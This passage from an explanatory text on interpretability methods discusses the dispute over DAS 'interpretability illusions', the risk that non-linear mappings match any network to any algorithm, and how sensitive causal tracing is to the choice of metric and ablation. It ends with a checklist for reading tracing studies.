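Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to find one direction among the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8 and another in the whole state after that layer, both at the last token. Then they patched between sentences in which the names had swapped places. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Above 100 per cent, the model on average preferred the wrong name:

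| What they patched | MLP neurons | Whole state |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All directions | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the whole state, "the part that has no effect" means the part that the name movers' queries ignore.)

In the MLP, removing the inactive part eliminated most of the effect, and patching all the neurons slightly favoured the right name. In the whole state, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the state is real and the one in the MLP is not. Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel each other out unless a patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random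 numbers.

Dormant pathways may also help explain why editing a fact can work in layers where causal tracing finds little. Makelov and colleagues imitated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL by changing a single direction in an MLP's hidden activations. In several layers, this worked about as well as ROME, but removing the inactive part of the direction eliminated nearly all the effect. An edit can therefore change the answer even if the model doesn't normally recall the fact from that layer.

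### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these are ordinary facts about how networks represent information. An input usually changes a state in many directions at once, and some of these directions don't affect the next layer. A sound direction can therefore include an inactive part, so they reject the test that removes this part.

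A toy network from Makelov and colleagues illustrates this. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and calculates its output as 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, which is x. Both groups agree that the third number carries the signal. If the recipient has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5, patching the third number changes the output from 1 to 5. After Wu and colleagues removed the inactive part of the patched direction, patching raised the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

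This result depends on the length of the direction. Removing the inactive part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues kept the shorter length, whereas a patch along a direction normally uses a length of 1. With that length, the hidden numbers become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the correct direction passes. But the misleading direction, which combines the first two numbers, also passes. The output depends on only one direction in this network, so the test can't distinguish a sound explanation from a misleading one.

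Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP made GPT-2 give the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a patch can halve the logit difference by lowering the right answer's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, which has no practical effect. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a patch to one of them that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The average logit difference in their experiment was about 3.5, so the two names were not nearly tied as they are in Wu and colleagues' example.

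Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may do no more than produce the donor's answer. The experiments on names avoid this weakness because they tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Both groups locate the position signal in the same place, but they disagree about how to describe what happens in the MLP. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps in the whole state after layer 8 gave the predicted answer in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for swaps in the MLP's neurons. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching whole states, which is safer for tracing a stored result because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token has to go through the whole state there.

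### How flexible the mapping may be

DAS describes a state by its values along straight directions. Some models store certain values in more complicated patterns, which seems a good reason to let the search use curved ones too. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without any limit on these patterns, researchers can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs lead to different states and that the states can produce every possible output.

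These two assumptions suggest why the match is possible. If every problem leaves a unique state, a sufficiently powerful mapping can map the state for "(2+3)×4" to a sum of 5, even if the network never added anything. After a swap changes the 5 to a 7, the mapping can return a state that makes the network output 28. The mapping then does the arithmetic, and the network only provides a unique state for each problem and a way to produce each answer.

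Experiments confirm that this can happen. Sutter and colleagues achieved 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the Mary and John task with language models that had random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't solve the task. They reached over 80 per cent with random networks on the task that Geiger and colleagues had used to test DAS, which compares two pairs of inputs. More flexible mappings also removed differences between layers that Geiger and colleagues had observed.

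Restricting the search to linear mappings prevents this trivial success, but it may miss values that a model stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple mapping with lower accuracy and a complex one with higher accuracy. Grant and colleagues use only linear mappings and write that this trivial success raises questions about what non-linear interventions reveal. Using linear mappings isn't enough on its own, because the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe are linear directions.

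As a safeguard, researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search succeeds there too, the interchange accuracy provides little evidence about what the trained model has learned. Researchers can also compare how complex a mapping each model needs. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler mappings became enough for perfect accuracy as the Pythia models were trained. Training therefore changes the states in a way that a comparison at equal complexity could detect, even though a powerful enough mapping succeeds at every stage of training.

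### Other prompts and other methods

A result may also depend on choices that seem purely technical. Zhang and Nanda compared how much the MLPs matter at the last token of a subject and at its middle tokens, by adding up the effects of restoring them across all layers of GPT-2 XL. The table gives the effect at the last token divided by the effect at the middle tokens:

| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
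|---|---|---|
| Matched subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

One combination makes the last token more than four times as important as the middle ones, while another makes it less important than they are. One of these maps alone would therefore be weak evidence that the model gathers facts at the last token of the subject, though other evidence, such as the attention knockouts of Geva and colleagues, supports that claim.

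Restoring several layers together also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise and measured effects in probability. When they restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as when they restored the layers one at a time and added up the effects. The layers may depend on each other, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from passing between them. In either case, the peak is an effect of the whole group and doesn't identify a single layer.

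Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite Miller and others (2024) and Méloux and others (2026) as finding that evaluations of circuits also vary widely with the ablation method, the prompts and even the sample of data. For example, the faithfulness score of the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John depended on what replaced the other heads' outputs.

Success on a benchmark may not carry over to language models. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, so they can check the results against the programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. A method can therefore do well on such networks without being tested on the interactions common in trained language models.

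Researchers can guard against a lucky choice of prompts by finding a direction or circuit on one set and testing it on another with new names, numbers and sentence structures. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS can overfit when its training sentences contain only a few names. Repeating the analysis on several random samples of prompts shows whether it finds the same components each time, and repeating it with another ablation method shows whether the components it finds depend on what replaced the ablated parts.

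### A checklist for reading a tracing study

1. What differs between the clean and the corrupted input, and could anything besides the studied value explain the effect?
2. Do the tokens line up, or did the researchers patch states between unrelated positions?
3. Did the replacement come from a real input, and how far did the patched states depart from natural ones?
4. If the researchers patched only one direction, did patching the whole state have a similar effect?
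5. How flexible was the mapping, and would the same search have succeeded on an untrained model?
6. Did the test use names, numbers and sentence structures that were absent from the search?
7. Did the result survive a different score, a different ablation method and a new sample of prompts?
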